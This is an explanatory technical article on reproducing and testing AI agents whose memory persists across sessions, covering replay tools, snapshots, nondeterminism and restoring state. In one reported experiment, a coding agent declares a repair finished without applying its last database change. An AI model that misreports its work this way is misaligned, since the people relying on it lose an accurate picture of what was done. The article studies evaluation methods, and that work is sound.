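# Reproducing and evaluating the behaviour of agents whose memory persists across sessions

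## Agents with persistent memory and what a test of them must fix

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model produces text, and the program parses it into an action, such as a database query or a booking, and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Many agents start each task with no record of earlier ones. An agent with persistent memory keeps a record after a session (one continuous conversation) ends and reads it in later sessions. This lets a coding assistant retain a repository's conventions for weeks, or a support agent follow a customer's case across several conversations.

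When a session ends, the conversation drops out of the model's input and the model's weights stay unchanged, so the agent keeps only what it or the software around it saved to durable storage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, distinguishes agents with this persistent memory from "episodic" agents, which reset after each task. A tester can put an episodic agent back in the same situation by restoring the task and sending the same prompt, but a persistent agent's model also receives input that depends on the agent's history.

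Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to book travel. In March an employee tells it that the hotel limit is £150 a night, and in June she tells it that the limit is now £200. In July she asks it to book a room in Leeds and doesn't mention price. Two rooms are available, one at £140 by the ring road and one at £185 next door to her meeting. If the assistant uses the June limit, it can book the £185 room. If it uses the March limit, it books the £140 room. If it has neither, it may ask her or guess. The model and the request are the same in all three cases.

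### The memory cycle

Memory passes through four steps: write, store, retrieve and use. In the write step, the memory system may keep a verbatim copy of a session's dialogue or a few facts that a language model picked out. It has to do this before anyone knows what the later question will be. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the write-before-query barrier in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. In March, for example, the £150 may have been one remark among twenty about trains and breakfast. The result goes into the memory store, a persistent record where later writes can merge, overwrite or delete it. When the July request arrives, the system selects part of the store and gives it to the model as the retrieved context. The model, called the reader, then produces the answer or action, and it can still book the wrong room when the retrieved context contains the right figure.

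Zhu and colleagues, whose benchmark AgingBench follows agents over many sessions, put the writing half of the cycle into one line:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

M(t) is the memory store at the start of session t, H(t) is that session's dialogue, and U is the write function. θ is the write configuration, which consists of the memory system's own model, its prompts, and settings such as a word limit.

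The rule takes its own previous output as input. July's store is built from June's, which was built from May's, so a figure lost in an April rewrite stays lost unless the original dialogue survives somewhere. U also often calls a language model, whose output varies between runs, so running the same software twice on the same March and June conversations can produce two different stores.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) express reading from memory as y ~ π(· | x, r(x, ℓ)). The model π samples a response y given the input x and the context r that the system retrieves after ℓ past interactions. The no-memory baseline uses the same model and input, but r is empty.

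### Kinds of memory store

The simplest design keeps a raw log of every message, so nothing is lost at the write step, and builds an index to search the log. HippoRAG 2, one of ten memory systems in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, belongs to this family. The travel assistant's log would hold both the March and the June sentence. Since the two have nearly the same wording, a search for "hotel limit" could rank either one first. If the search returns both, the reader has to work out from the dates which one still applies.

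Other systems store extracted facts. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe their own company's product, in which a language model reads each new pair of messages, together with a running summary and the ten preceding messages, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system looks up the ten most similar stored facts, and the model outputs one of four operations (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP, which does nothing). The hotel limit in July depends on which operation the model chose in June. UPDATE can replace £150 with £200, ADD keeps both, and NOOP keeps only £150. DELETE removes £150 and leaves no limit unless £200 is also added. Timing may matter as well, because a separate process refreshes the running summary on its own schedule, so the model might extract facts using an older or newer summary.

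A third design rewrites a summary after each session and gives the reader the whole summary. The system that Zhu and colleagues call Consolidating works this way, within a fixed word limit. In their tests, it tracked the latest value of a changing fact well but lost facts that never changed. The travel assistant would probably remember the £200 but might forget that the employee needs a step-free room, which the employee mentioned only once, in March.

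Another kind of memory consists of plain files that the agent edits itself. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in Markdown text files, and its *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state" beyond what is on disk. A file called MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and loads at the start of each session. Daily notes go into dated files, and only today's and yesterday's load automatically in a new session. If the agent wrote the £150 into MEMORY.md in March and the £200 only into a daily note in June, both figures would load the day after the June session. In July only the £150 would load, even with the files unchanged, because the June note would be too old. The agent could still find the £200 by searching. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a similar facility for its Claude models. Claude checks a directory of files before it starts a task, and the customer's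 own application stores those files, so a tester can easily copy them.

The choice of model inside θ matters more for some of these designs than for others. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Mem0 gave a superseded value for 87% of revised facts with gpt-4o-mini as its model and for 35% with gpt-6-luna. For a basic raw-log system, the rate fell only from 57% to 54%. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a better model helps only at the stages it performs, and in a raw log it does none of the writing. These results come from one team's preprint and are based on generated conversations, but they give testers a practical reason to record which model wrote the memory as well as which model reads it.

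### The rest of the agent's state

The memory store is one part of the agent state, which is everything that can affect the agent's next action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write this state as a tuple of the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory or retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment, which covers files, databases, live web data and the time. A tester must also add the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) and the state of the random-number generator.

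Some of what persists between sessions is easy to overlook because it isn't usually called memory. Ding and colleagues list task ledgers, permissions, stored credentials, conditions that trigger the agent to act unprompted, and commitments it has already made in the outside world. If the travel assistant reserved a room in Leeds in June and never cancelled it, the reservation is still in the hotel's database, even if the assistant's notes don't mention it. However good the assistant's memory is, the July request will fail if its login to the booking site has expired.

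The model version is the one component a tester may be unable to keep. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. Anyone who had built a test on that model had two months to rerun it through the API.

### Why the same state can give different output

Even with all of this held still, two runs can part ways. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

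p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example of a support agent with four possible next moves. At T = 1, the most likely move, looking up the order, has a probability of 0.637, and escalating the case has 0.202, so about one run in five escalates. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. A different draw might only produce a synonym in a chat, but in an agent it can produce a different tool call, which returns a different result that every later step builds on.

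The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A second run therefore yields the same tokens as the first if the weights, input, decoding software, seed and numerical execution all match. The seed fixes only the draws, so room prices can still change between runs, and a search index can still return the March note today and the June note tomorrow.

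At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random, but on a hosted service this often fails to give identical output. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c). A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in batches, the size of the batch changes with traffic, and the order of the additions can change with the size of the batch. Horace He gave this explanation in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) reports that code released with the post keeps the arithmetic the same at any batch size and ran one open model, Qwen3-8B, deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a program for serving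 models. People who run the model themselves can use these fixes, but customers of a hosted service can't control how their requests are batched.

The rounding differences are tiny and mostly harmless, but at temperature zero they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. For software that samples, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation across several processor types and batch sizes was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is about equally likely to choose either of two hotel limits is in that middle range.

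Anthropic warns in the documentation for one of its programming libraries that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they set the temperature, so a tester may not be able to set it to zero.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much variation is left. They ran three models in two agent programs, each at two temperatures, ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in one of the programs solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across its ten passes. Devstral-2, which they reached through its maker's hosted service, had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in the other program at the same temperature. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but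 20.4% at zero, so a tester who picks zero for repeatability could measure a noticeably worse agent than the one people use.

### Three things a test can try to reproduce

Someone who claims to have reproduced the July booking could mean quite different things by it.

They may have reproduced one recorded run. In a replay, software serves recorded results in place of some or all of the live calls. If every model reply and tool result comes from the log, the assistant picks the £140 room each time. Record-and-replay tools do this. A replay helps an engineer see which note the system retrieved and what the reader did with it, but it does not show how often the assistant would pick that room.

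They may instead have reproduced the starting state. The tester saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the agent state or a named part of it, then restores it and lets the agent run with live calls, so the test is a rerun. Al-Tawaha and colleagues test this way. They build the memory from the first ℓ interactions, freeze it as read-only, and send a fixed set of test inputs, or probes, that never enter the store, so every probe runs against the same memory. A rerun of the July request may end with the £185 room even though the original ended with the one by the ring road. The reproduction still succeeds, because it was meant to match the conditions and leave the outcome free. The easiest starting state to reproduce is the fresh state, with an empty memory store, but the July request is a poor test from there because no limit is on record.

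The third possibility is a distribution of outcomes over repeated reruns. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Either number alone would mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates success in one attempt, success when retries are available, and success in every attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formulas. If c of m runs succeed, then

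pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

estimates the chance that all k do, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Say the travel assistant respects the £200 limit in 7 of 10 reruns. Then pass@3 is 0.99 and pass^3 is 0.29. For a coding agent that can try again until its tests pass, the higher figure may be fair. A traveller whose room comes with no refund should care about the lower one.

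For an agent with memory, the tester also has to decide where each rerun starts. Ten reruns from the July snapshot hold the notes fixed and capture variation in how the agent retrieves and uses them. Ten reruns from March repeat the write step for both conversations, so they also capture the runs in which the June note never reached the store. The July figure describes this firm's assistant as it stands, and the March figure describes the design. Bjarnason and colleagues' results bear only on the narrower question, the one the July reruns address, because both of their agent programs kept the full conversation without summarising it. They left the study of randomness from summarising to future work.

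## Recording and replaying a run

A replay runs the agent's program again and serves it recorded results. In a full replay, every model reply and tool result comes from the record. In a partial replay, some calls go to the live model or tool. A rerun makes all its calls live. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for agents, calls running a prompt again a month later "a new experiment", because the provider may have changed the model by then.

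Recording and replaying a run is a technique older than language models. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions two earlier forms: the rr debugger, which records a program's execution so that a programmer can step through it again, and VCR-style test libraries, which save a web service's replies on "cassettes". The word "replay" has no settled meaning in work on agents. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses it for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, including one with live calls, so anyone reading a "replay" score should check whether the model was live.

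Resuming a saved process is different from replaying a run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, the system restores both, and the agent continues live with a summary of what went wrong. Nothing before the checkpoint runs again. In a replay, the program goes through the old run from the beginning, so it also tests the ordinary code between the calls, such as the code that assembles a prompt or parses a reply.

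### What the recorder saves

Suppose that in the travel assistant's July session, the program searched memory for "hotel limit" and got the March note, which gave a limit of £150. The model received the note and requested a hotel search, which returned the two rooms. The model chose the one at £140, and the booking tool returned a confirmation. A recorder between the program and each of these services passes every call through and saves the request, the response and their place in the sequence. During a full replay, it intercepts the same calls and returns the saved responses, which avoids new model charges and a second hotel booking.

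The recorder must match each request to its saved response. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that does this with keys built from hashes. A hash is a short string that changes if any character of the input text changes. For a model call, the key is a hash of the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. For a tool call, the key is the tool's name plus a hash of its arguments. When a later request has the same key, ActiveGraph returns the saved response.

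Trivial differences break this kind of match. If the program puts the current time into the prompt, the hash is different on every run. ActiveGraph therefore forbids the code around the model from reading the clock, drawing random numbers or creating fresh identifiers by itself, and requires it to make every outside call through the framework. The code takes the time from the recorded event instead. The framework doesn't check these rules in advance, so a developer who breaks them finds out when a replay fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises recording clock readings and random choices as events alongside the model's outputs.

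A key made only from the request also can't distinguish identical requests that need different responses, which matters for memory. An assistant may search for "hotel limit" at the start of a session, save a new limit, and search again. Their position in the run distinguishes the two searches. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers calls separately for each name, so the second memory search gets the second saved result. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks both the position and the content of the request.

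It's also easy to record too little. At its default capture level, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of the results of tools that a developer has declared in Python. A hash can show that a result changed, but a replay can't recover the result from it. If a memory search were declared this way, the recording would contain a hash of the March note but not its text.

### When the agent asks something new

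The simplest way to replay a run is to play the saved responses back in order. Khatchadourian points out that this isn't enough if the agent makes different queries the second time. In his experiments on synthetic financial cases, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent handled a record with a negative trade price three times and decided each time to quarantine it. In the first run it fetched the exception details, looked at earlier fixes twice, queried the reference data and then called a tool that escalates to a human. In the other two it queried the reference data second and never escalated. Playing back the first run's responses in order would have answered the second run's reference data query with a list of earlier fixes.

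Across 50 such cases, with three runs each, that agent's decisions agreed across all three runs in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. (The logging software filled in a default label when it couldn't read a decision, so some of the 84% may not reflect real decisions.) Khatchadourian's protocol therefore separates live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the tester supplies either a frozen environment or a stated policy for tool responses, including a rule for calls with no match. The model can still run live in a controlled replay, so the replay is often partial.

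ActiveGraph offers two such rules. In strict mode, it runs the agent's code again, compares each event with the one recorded at the same point, and stops at the first difference and reports that event. In permissive mode, the default when loading a run, it returns the recorded response to every request whose hash matches and sends the rest to the live model. If a developer has edited one prompt, the live model answers that call and the reply goes into the log of a new run. Strict mode is useful for checking whether the record is complete. Permissive mode is useful for trying out a change, but its result may mix recorded responses with new ones.

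Nakajima calls a clean strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. This is true of rebuilding the run from its log, but, as Nakajima also makes clear, it does not mean that the live agent would do the same thing again. The evidence is one demonstration, an investment-research task with 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced byte-identical logs, but both took all their responses from files that ship with the software. Nakajima is describing his own project and reports no wider evaluation.

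NovaFabric, unlike ActiveGraph, is strict by default. Its replay fails if a call has no saved response, if a tool call doesn't match, or if a saved response goes unused. The last check would catch an assistant that skipped its memory search. The permissive option warns and continues instead, so some model calls can go to the real provider. Tool calls that might change something outside the replay need a separate permission. Without that requirement, a permissive replay of the July session could book a second room in Leeds.

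### When a replay is guaranteed to match

Luan and colleagues work on systems in which several agents cooperate. Their tool, SymTrace, replays a failed run up to a chosen step and goes live from there. They state four conditions for the replayed part to match the original:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the runtime configuration stay fixed.
2. The program's own steps are deterministic, so the same state, input and response always lead to the same next step.
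3. The recorder captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state.
4. The replay returns a saved response only after checking the request's position and content, and it checks each rebuilt step against a hash of the original.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because its replies come from the record. But the conditions are hard to meet for an agent with memory, because the starting state in condition 1 includes the memory store as it stood in July, and condition 3 covers every read from it.

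The evaluation of SymTrace used 536 failed runs of three multi-agent programs on web tasks. Each failure was rerun completely three times and replayed three times, with each replay switching to live calls at the step where human annotators had located the failure. The same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns and 81% of the replays. It recurred in all three reruns for 41% of the failures and in all three replays for 52%.

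The replayed steps matched the original every time, so the misses came from the live part or from errors by the judge, the language model that decided whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request normally in the original run but refused it in the replay for exceeding the rate limit. Also, 71% of the cases reused only two or three steps, so most replays held little fixed. The advantage over a rerun grew to about 26 percentage points when at least nine steps came from the record. These results all come from one team and one model, deepseek-v4-flash.

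The guarantee covers only the agent's software. Replaying a saved "booking confirmed" gives the agent the same message as before, but it doesn't create a reservation. If the employee had then asked for a later arrival date, and the tester ran that part of the session live, the assistant would try to change a booking that the hotel's test system had never received. Luan and colleagues say the live part must not depend on such a write unless the tester has restored the outside service or can safely repeat the write. Testers can use snapshots to restore databases.

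### Cut-point replay

If an agent succeeds on a single rerun after a code change, that is weak evidence that the change fixed the problem, because the agent may have succeeded by chance. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times under the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

Chawla and Koul propose cut-point replay. The developer marks each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time the program passes one. The developer then chooses which of these steps to replay from the record and which to run live with new code.

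One of their test cases is a trading agent whose user wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock. The order tool treated 1,000 as the number of shares, worth roughly $190,000. In the cut-point test, the model's first reply comes from the record, so the agent always requests the same bad sale. The order tool and the final model call run live. If the developer has added a cap on the value of an order, the tool blocks the sale and the test passes. If every call came from the record, the tool's code would never run, and the test would reproduce the bad sale whether or not the cap existed.

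Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures, including a mistaken refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. They also ran the full replays 20 times and found no differences.

Those 20 clean repetitions prove very little about real agents. Chawla and Koul replaced the model with a fixed stand-in that returns the same reply every time, so the replays had no randomness, and they acknowledge that the determinism is partly by construction. Even in a system with randomness, 20 clean repeats of one incident would be compatible with a divergence rate as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit, since 0.86 to the power 20 is about 0.05). The six incidents have three steps each, with no loops or retries, and the same two people wrote the failures, the repairs and the checks. The test does show that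 the mechanism works as designed on simple cases.

They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing a comparison or a constant, and the cut-point tests detected 51. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141. Some were in code that the recorded input never reached, and others moved a threshold that the input exceeded anyway. Each recording exercises only one input and, for an agent with memory, one state of the memory store.

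### Why memory is harder to replay

Chronicle saves a call's input and output, but not the work in between. Chawla and Koul say this is faithful as long as the output depends only on the recorded input, and they make an exception for calls that read hidden state, such as a clock or a database. This exception covers most memory systems, because the output of a memory search depends on what the store holds. A search for "hotel limit" can return different results in May and July if the store has changed.

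In a full replay this does no harm, because the replay returns the saved note and the session runs as before. It causes problems when part of the run is live. Say a developer believes the June session lost the £200 because of a badly worded instruction for extracting facts. She fixes the instruction and tests it on the recorded June and July sessions, with the writing code live and the July search served from the record. The new code stores £200 correctly, but the search still returns the recorded £150, so the test fails even though her fix worked. If she runs the search live instead, it reads whichever store she has connected, which may now hold notes from September. Chronicle would not detect the problem in either case, because it checks how many times the program makes each served call, and that number hasn't changed.

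Some memory reads do not appear as calls. OpenClaw, for example, loads its MEMORY.md file at the start of each session. A recorder that wraps only model and tool calls would capture the file's text as part of the prompt, but on replay the program would open the file again and might load different notes. If the replay tool matches prompts by hash, the changed prompt would not match the record, and a strict replay would correctly stop. A tool that matches calls only by their order would return the model's old reply to the changed prompt.

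The way out is to record the store's reads and writes as well. Some systems do this by making the log itself the memory. In ActiveGraph, the agent's working state is whatever results from applying the logged events in order. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent whose only memory of its sessions is an append-only log, meaning that the software adds records and never alters old ones. The state after event k is

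M(k) = F(M(k−1), e(k))

where e(k) is the k-th recorded change and F applies it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the state of a running agent system. If the starting state, the events and their order are the same, and F is deterministic, only one final state is possible. The proof is a short induction, since the states agree at the start and each step preserves the agreement.

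F differs from the write function U in Zhu and colleagues' formula, which can produce a different store each time it runs on the same conversation. F only carries out a decision already made by U. The log therefore has to contain that decision, "replace £150 with £200", because the June conversation alone is not enough to rebuild the store.

Even with a perfectly rebuilt store, we can't be sure what the model saw. *RegenHarness* (2026), which concerns robot agents, uses a log of this kind to reconstruct how far a task had got. It adds that replaying the model's decisions exactly would also require the original context, the available options, the configuration, the model's outputs and any randomness, and that capturing all of these everywhere is still unfinished. The recorder should save the retrieved context word for word, because a search over the same notes can return them in a different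 order, and a pointer to a note isn't enough if the agent can edit the note later.

ActiveGraph replays a log from the beginning every time and can't yet compact it, which Nakajima lists as a limitation for long-lived runs. An assistant used daily for a year would need snapshots that replay could start from.

### Replaying July with a different note

With a complete record, a full replay of the July session shows why the employee who complained ended up by the ring road. The search returned only the March note, so the model received a limit of £150 and chose the room that fitted it. If the record also covers writes to the store, the developer can check whether the assistant saved the £200 limit in June. With only the July session on record, the developer can't tell whether the assistant never wrote that note or the search failed to find it.

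The replay can't show her whether the assistant would have booked the £185 room if it had found £200 in the note. Changing the note in the record changes the model's prompt, and no saved reply exists for the new prompt, so a strict replay stops. A tool that looks up replies by position alone returns the July reply, and the assistant books the £140 room again. The model never received the corrected note, so the repeated booking doesn't show that the note makes no difference.

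Tools that let a tester alter a recorded run need checking to see whether the alteration reaches the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that in NovaFabric's experimental "what if" mode, a substituted model reply reaches the rerunning agent, but a substituted tool result changes only the output record. If memory search is a tool, the new limit would appear in that record but have no effect on the booking.

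To find out, the developer has to run the model. ActiveGraph can fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing live from there, leaving the original unchanged. She could fork just before the July search, put £200 in the memory store, connect the booking tool to a test system and see which room the assistant picks. The model's reply may vary between forks, so she would run several with £150 and several with £200, and compare how often each amount leads to the room next to the meeting.

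## Saving and restoring the agent's state

To fork the July session, the developer needs the travel assistant's state from just before the memory search. A snapshot provides this, but snapshot tools differ widely in how much they copy. One copies a folder of files, another a database, and another a whole virtual machine. Reports of tests that started from a snapshot should therefore list what it contained.

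*Returning to Development States* (2026) describes how an agent can fail when part of its earlier state is missing. A coding agent had to finish a half-completed repair to an inventory service, and the final check needed data in a SQLite database. Five runs started from the original task, with none of the earlier work; five from a git patch, which included the changed code but not the database; and five from a snapshot of the whole machine. The agent finished the repair in four of the snapshot runs and in none of the others. In the fifth snapshot run, the database had been restored, but the agent declared the job done without applying the last change to it. The experimenters built the task to depend on the database, so the result doesn't show how often a code patch is insufficient.

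### What a snapshot has to hold

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a preprint from their company AlphaBitCore, sorts the things a run depends on into three classes. A deterministic dependency gives the same result whenever the program repeats it from the same inputs. A capturable dependency ("snapshot-able" in the paper) can change, but a copy made at the time can stand in for it. An uncaptured dependency affects the run but leaves no copy, so a replay isn't guaranteed to reproduce it.

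The table below applies these classes to an agent with memory. Two of its items, the embedding model and the index, are used for search. The embedding model turns each note into a list of numbers, and the index stores those numbers so that a search can find notes with a similar meaning.

| Item | What to save | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Every record with its dates, including superseded ones, and any running summary | Capturable |
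| Index | A copy of the index itself | Capturable, or deterministic if the same store always produces the same index |
| Embedding-model version | The weights, or the exact version name on a hosted service | Capturable if the tester holds the weights, otherwise uncaptured |
| Prompts | The templates for reading and writing memory, and the version of the code that fills them in | Capturable text, deterministic code |
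| Reader version | The weights or exact version name, and the same for the model that writes the memory | Capturable if the tester holds the weights, otherwise uncaptured |
| Files | Everything the agent can read or edit, including its instructions | Capturable |
| Tool state | Local databases, open sessions and the current directory | Capturable locally, uncaptured in remote services |
| Clock | The time of the session, which the restored agent receives in place of the real time | Capturable |
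| Random-number state | The generator's position in its sequence as well as its seed | Capturable locally, uncaptured inside a hosted model |
| Credentials | Which accounts and permissions the agent had, and when they expire | The list is capturable, the service's acceptance of them is not |

Testers can easily forget to restore the clock, which an agent with dated notes depends on. If a tester restores a July snapshot of OpenClaw in September without setting the clock back to July, the agent looks for September's daily notes and starts without the ones it loaded in July.

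Credentials cause a different problem, because an exact copy may be undesirable. A snapshot containing passwords spreads them to every test machine, and restoring an old permission can give the agent powers that someone has since withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime whose checkpoints include information about permissions. When the runtime forks an agent from a checkpoint, it rechecks the permissions and drops any that have expired, have been revoked, or allowed only a limited number of uses. This is safer, but the fork is no longer an exact copy of the agent. If the travel assistant had a single-use permission in July to exceed the hotel limit, the fork wouldn't have it.

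*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling a snapshot with the last event it includes and the software and schema versions that can read it. Software that can't interpret a snapshot should reject it, because loading only part of it creates a state that the original run never had. A tester can also create such a state by copying the notes at noon and the index five minutes later, if the assistant saves a new limit in between.

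Rhodes and Kang prove that a replay reaches the original result if the recorded context is complete and the program is deterministic. The proof assumes that the developers declared everything the run depends on, and an undeclared dependency can't be found from the record alone. Their evidence comes from a prototype on one machine, and they left measuring how well replays keep working over a month to later work. Their list of things to hold constant includes a hash of the memory snapshot, which a tester can use to check a copy of the snapshot but not to recreate it.

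### Copying the store or rebuilding it

If nobody saved the store in July, the developer might still have the transcripts from March and June. She could run them through the memory system again and use the resulting store. She might also have to do this if a software update has made the old copy unreadable.

Rebuilding memory from the original records works well for a raw log, but a language model that extracts or summarises notes may produce a different store the second time. The order of the records also matters. *RoutePrism* (2026) compared memory that the MemoChat system had built from the same records in two different orders. All 63 pairs had different contents, even after the comparison ignored generated identifiers and timestamps. Rebuilds that used frozen inputs, a fixed software version and no model calls returned exactly the same context as the originals in 125 of 126 cases. In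 the other case, only the order of tied results differed. A rebuild can therefore be very accurate when the tester keeps the inputs, their order and the software, and does not call a live model.

The size of the pieces can also matter. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports feeding long chat histories into Mem0 in batches of five exchanges and recording which old notes Mem0's model received to compare with the new material. The recorded notes related to whichever fact the software had processed last, which was usually not the fact under study. The experimenters corrected this by adding the turn with the updated fact on its own. A developer who rebuilds the June memory in pieces of a different size from those the live assistant used could likewise give the model different old notes, and the model might add the £200 as a new note where the live assistant had replaced the £150.

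All this affects average scores surprisingly little. *SubtleMemory* (2026) describes repeating the whole process, from writing the memory to marking the answers, for six memory systems on two users' histories. Scores moved by 0.85 percentage points on average. *MemCode* (2026) reports between 1,199 and 1,212 correct answers to 1,540 questions across six runs at temperature zero, and names memory writing as one of several sources of the variation. Replacing the model that writes the memory also seems to have a limited effect. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), switching from a Qwen model to GPT-4o mini while keeping the original retrieval and answering changed most systems' accuracy by only a few points.

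A stable average can still hide changes in individual answers. In the *SubtleMemory* repeats, agreement between the original and repeated answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *MEME* (2026), one memory system's accuracy on a single type of task had a standard deviation of 0.15 over five repeats on ten test episodes. *MEME* attributes this to the system's search process, which makes several model calls per question. The developer who wants to explain the July booking needs to know whether one note survived the rebuild, and she can't learn that from a benchmark average. She should use a copy of the agent's state if one exists, and reserve rebuilding for tests of the design.

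### Checking a restored state

Copying saved files back can fail to restore the agent's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried to restore AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, by copying its database files back. The program still had the old databases open in memory and kept using them without raising an error. The problem showed up only when they compared the restored data with the saved data. A memory store that runs as a live database could fail in the same way, so it is sensible to restart the program after restoring its files.

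The usual way to check a restored state is to compare its hash with the original's. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026), a report on training an office-work model, describes three ways to restore a working state. The software can restore a snapshot, rebuild a fixed starting environment and repeat the agent's actions, or resume a session that is still open. It accepts the result only if hashes of the relevant state match. However, a hash covers only the data the software reads to compute it, and a snapshot that omits part of the state will still match its own copies.

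Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested what happens when a snapshot holds everything except the random-number generator's position. They took 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, and continued from each one with a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times, using the same seed as the original run. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the copies started again at the beginning of the random sequence, while the original run had already used part of it by the time of the snapshot. When the snapshot included the position, every continuation matched the original run.

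So a tester should compare a restored agent with the run it came from, not just with other restored copies. Comparing final grades isn't enough either, because the script kept retrying until a tool worked, which gave all these runs the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a model does.

### The AppWorld replay audit

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for this kind of hidden difference in a larger set of old runs. They studied all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by an agent using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Agents in AppWorld write code to operate simulated versions of services such as Spotify, Gmail and Venmo. Each replay started a new AppWorld environment and executed the archived code unchanged, without calling a model.

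They replayed every failure under two settings. Under the declared settings, the random-number generator started from seed 123 and then ran on. Under the alternative, the replay reset it to 123 before every interaction. They made two attempts at each failure per setting, 284 in total. They counted a case as reproduced only if both attempts matched the archive in the printed output, the files of database changes, and the final verdict with its test counts.

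Of the 71 cases, the declared settings reproduced 42 and the resets reproduced 68, including all 42. Much of this gap depends on what has to match for a case to count as reproduced.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Of the 29 cases that the declared settings failed to reproduce, 25 had stopped at a printed expiry time for a login token, the string that proves a user has logged in. AppWorld draws that expiry time at random. When Liu and Lu let the archived code continue, 24 of the 25 cases finished with the right database changes and verdict. This explains why the gap shrinks from 26 cases to four when the printed text is ignored. The 25th case was too slow to finish under either setting, so no row reaches 71.

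In those four, the output and verdict matched but the phone app's database did not. The differences included users, text messages and password-reset codes. A tester who looked only at the verdict would have accepted all four. Ignoring the printed text is harmless here because the archived code is fixed, but a live agent reads what its tools print and could react to a different expiry time.

Liu and Lu then examined one case that had passed every check under both settings. The database rows also matched, but the two versions differed in the state of the random-number generator and in the agent's latest login token. Liu and Lu first added a request that doesn't use the token, asking both versions for a password-reset code for the same email address. Both versions reported success and printed the same response, but the reset codes stored in their databases differed because each version had drawn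 its code from a different point in the random sequence. The codes matched when Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed just before the request. Either code would have worked, so this difference may have no practical effect.

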